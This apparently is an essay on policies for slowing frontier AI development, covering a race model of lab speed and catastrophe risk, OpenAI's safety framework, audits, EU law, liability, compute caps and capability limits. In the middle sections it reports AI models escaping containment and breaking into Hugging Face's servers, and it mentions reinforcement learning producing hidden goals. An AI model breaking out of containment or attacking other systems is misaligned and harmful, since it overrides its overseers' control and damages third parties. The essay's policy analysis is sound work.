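*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one developer can achieve by slowing down on its own. In the main scenario, three laboratories each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

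A common rule that served the laboratories' joint interest would stretch this from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk from 75% to 6%. It would allow only 0.06% of computing to be used for such research. If only one laboratory followed the rule, its rivals would slow down somewhat, and the risk would fall to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions taken from another group's scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the exact numbers.

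### Red lines and restraint in 2026

Voluntary limits can come under pressure, as OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, shows. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that the policy required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cyber risk. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also act independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

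Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that, after the Hugging Face break-in in July, several experts argued that the models involved had reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI's policy commits it to halting development. OpenAI, which wrote the policy and was also deciding whether it applied, didn't say whether it agreed. One of the experts, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, conceded that the wording left room for dispute, since it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the models might have used only some kinds.

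OpenAI paused some training in August and more in September, and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic lost its Department of Defense contracts rather than give up two limits on Claude's use, and several developers restricted their most capable models. These decisions are good evidence that companies sometimes put safety ahead of profit.

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence that AI companies will build safer kinds of AI. The pauses followed containment failures, and afterwards OpenAI went back to training the same general type of system. Its rivals did not wait. Google began giving partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force.

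In 2020, Russell didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, followed by either a solution or very strong restrictions on further development. The break-in was such a warning, but so far the response has mostly been measures that companies chose themselves and can relax.

### Audits and the law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is meant to make companies' safety work easier to check. According to Gan, each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Reuters reported in December that the companies must set up the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external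 auditor*). Minimum standards for the controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In the case of the two developers, it may improve the chance of catching one that races, but it wouldn't fine that developer. Gan calculates that if audits led every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5% of computing to 25%, the risk in the main scenario would fall from 75% to 54%. It wouldn't fall further because the laboratories would use some of the extra safety to go faster. With the same increase in safety research and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

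Outsiders may also learn little from the audits, since the Accord doesn't require companies to publish them. The government's voluntary scheme for vetting models before release has a similar problem. In September, the advocacy group ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to make the scheme's rules public. A law could go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June, has sections on transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection.

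European law already requires leading developers to have a safety policy, and its penalties include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. But it is unclear how far the law covers a model that a company is still testing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the research exemption covers the tests behind the recent break-ins (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*).

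In the Hugging Face case, the exemption might cover only the unreleased model, because OpenAI had just released the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. A lawyer for Hugging Face could also argue that an attack on another company's servers took place in real conditions. The question may soon be answered, as the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as this month, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December.

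### Liability and limits on computing

Aguirre proposes changing developers' incentives more directly, through strict liability. Anyone who built a system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence would have to pay for the harm it caused, even if nobody could prove negligence. Developers of weaker or more limited systems would have a "safe harbour" from this rule. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to choose purpose-built design, because leaving out one of the three properties could reduce their legal risk.

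Liability works best for damage that a company can afford to pay for. A firm worth £50 billion that caused £1 trillion of damage could pay for only a twentieth of it, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. For the most dangerous systems, Aguirre therefore also proposes hard caps on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce the caps through those companies and through security features in the chips.

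A cap has an advantage over the Accord because it also applies to developers who don't care about safety. But it would need regular tightening. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of eight times as much computing after three years. A cap would also need agreement between countries, at least in the long run. Aguirre accepts that the political will for this is missing.

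*Keep the Future Human* argues for waiting to build more powerful AI because the delay would do much less harm than a mistake. Its chapter on tool AI argues that controllable tools can provide almost everything people want, and that people can still build more powerful systems later if they learn to do so safely. It acknowledges that some cures would arrive later and that this would be a real harm. Patients who need those cures might disagree about how small that harm is.

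### A limit on how capable AI may become

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories could go beyond each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, says that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

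Unlike the Accord, this agreement addresses the competition between laboratories, because no signatory would have to slow down alone. However, each would still gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. Gan finds that, for this reason, a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't hold. The agreement would therefore need inspections and penalties, and would have to include any other developer that could catch up.

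A limit would also need a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Because lower perplexity means better prediction, the limit would forbid laboratories to go below a certain number without the required safeguards. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single figure that a laboratory can calculate easily.

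Jared Kaplan of Anthropic criticised this choice on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, although he offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to manipulate, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is particularly serious because a laboratory that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems rather than for predicting text. Reinforcement learning also brings the risk of hidden goals that worries Bengio and colleagues.

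A wider set of tests would be harder to get around, but publishing any measure might make a race between laboratories more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures for their own AI models, which help each judge how close the other is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, that kind of knowledge can increase the danger. An independent inspector could avoid this by checking the figures in confidence and announcing only whether a laboratory was within the limit.
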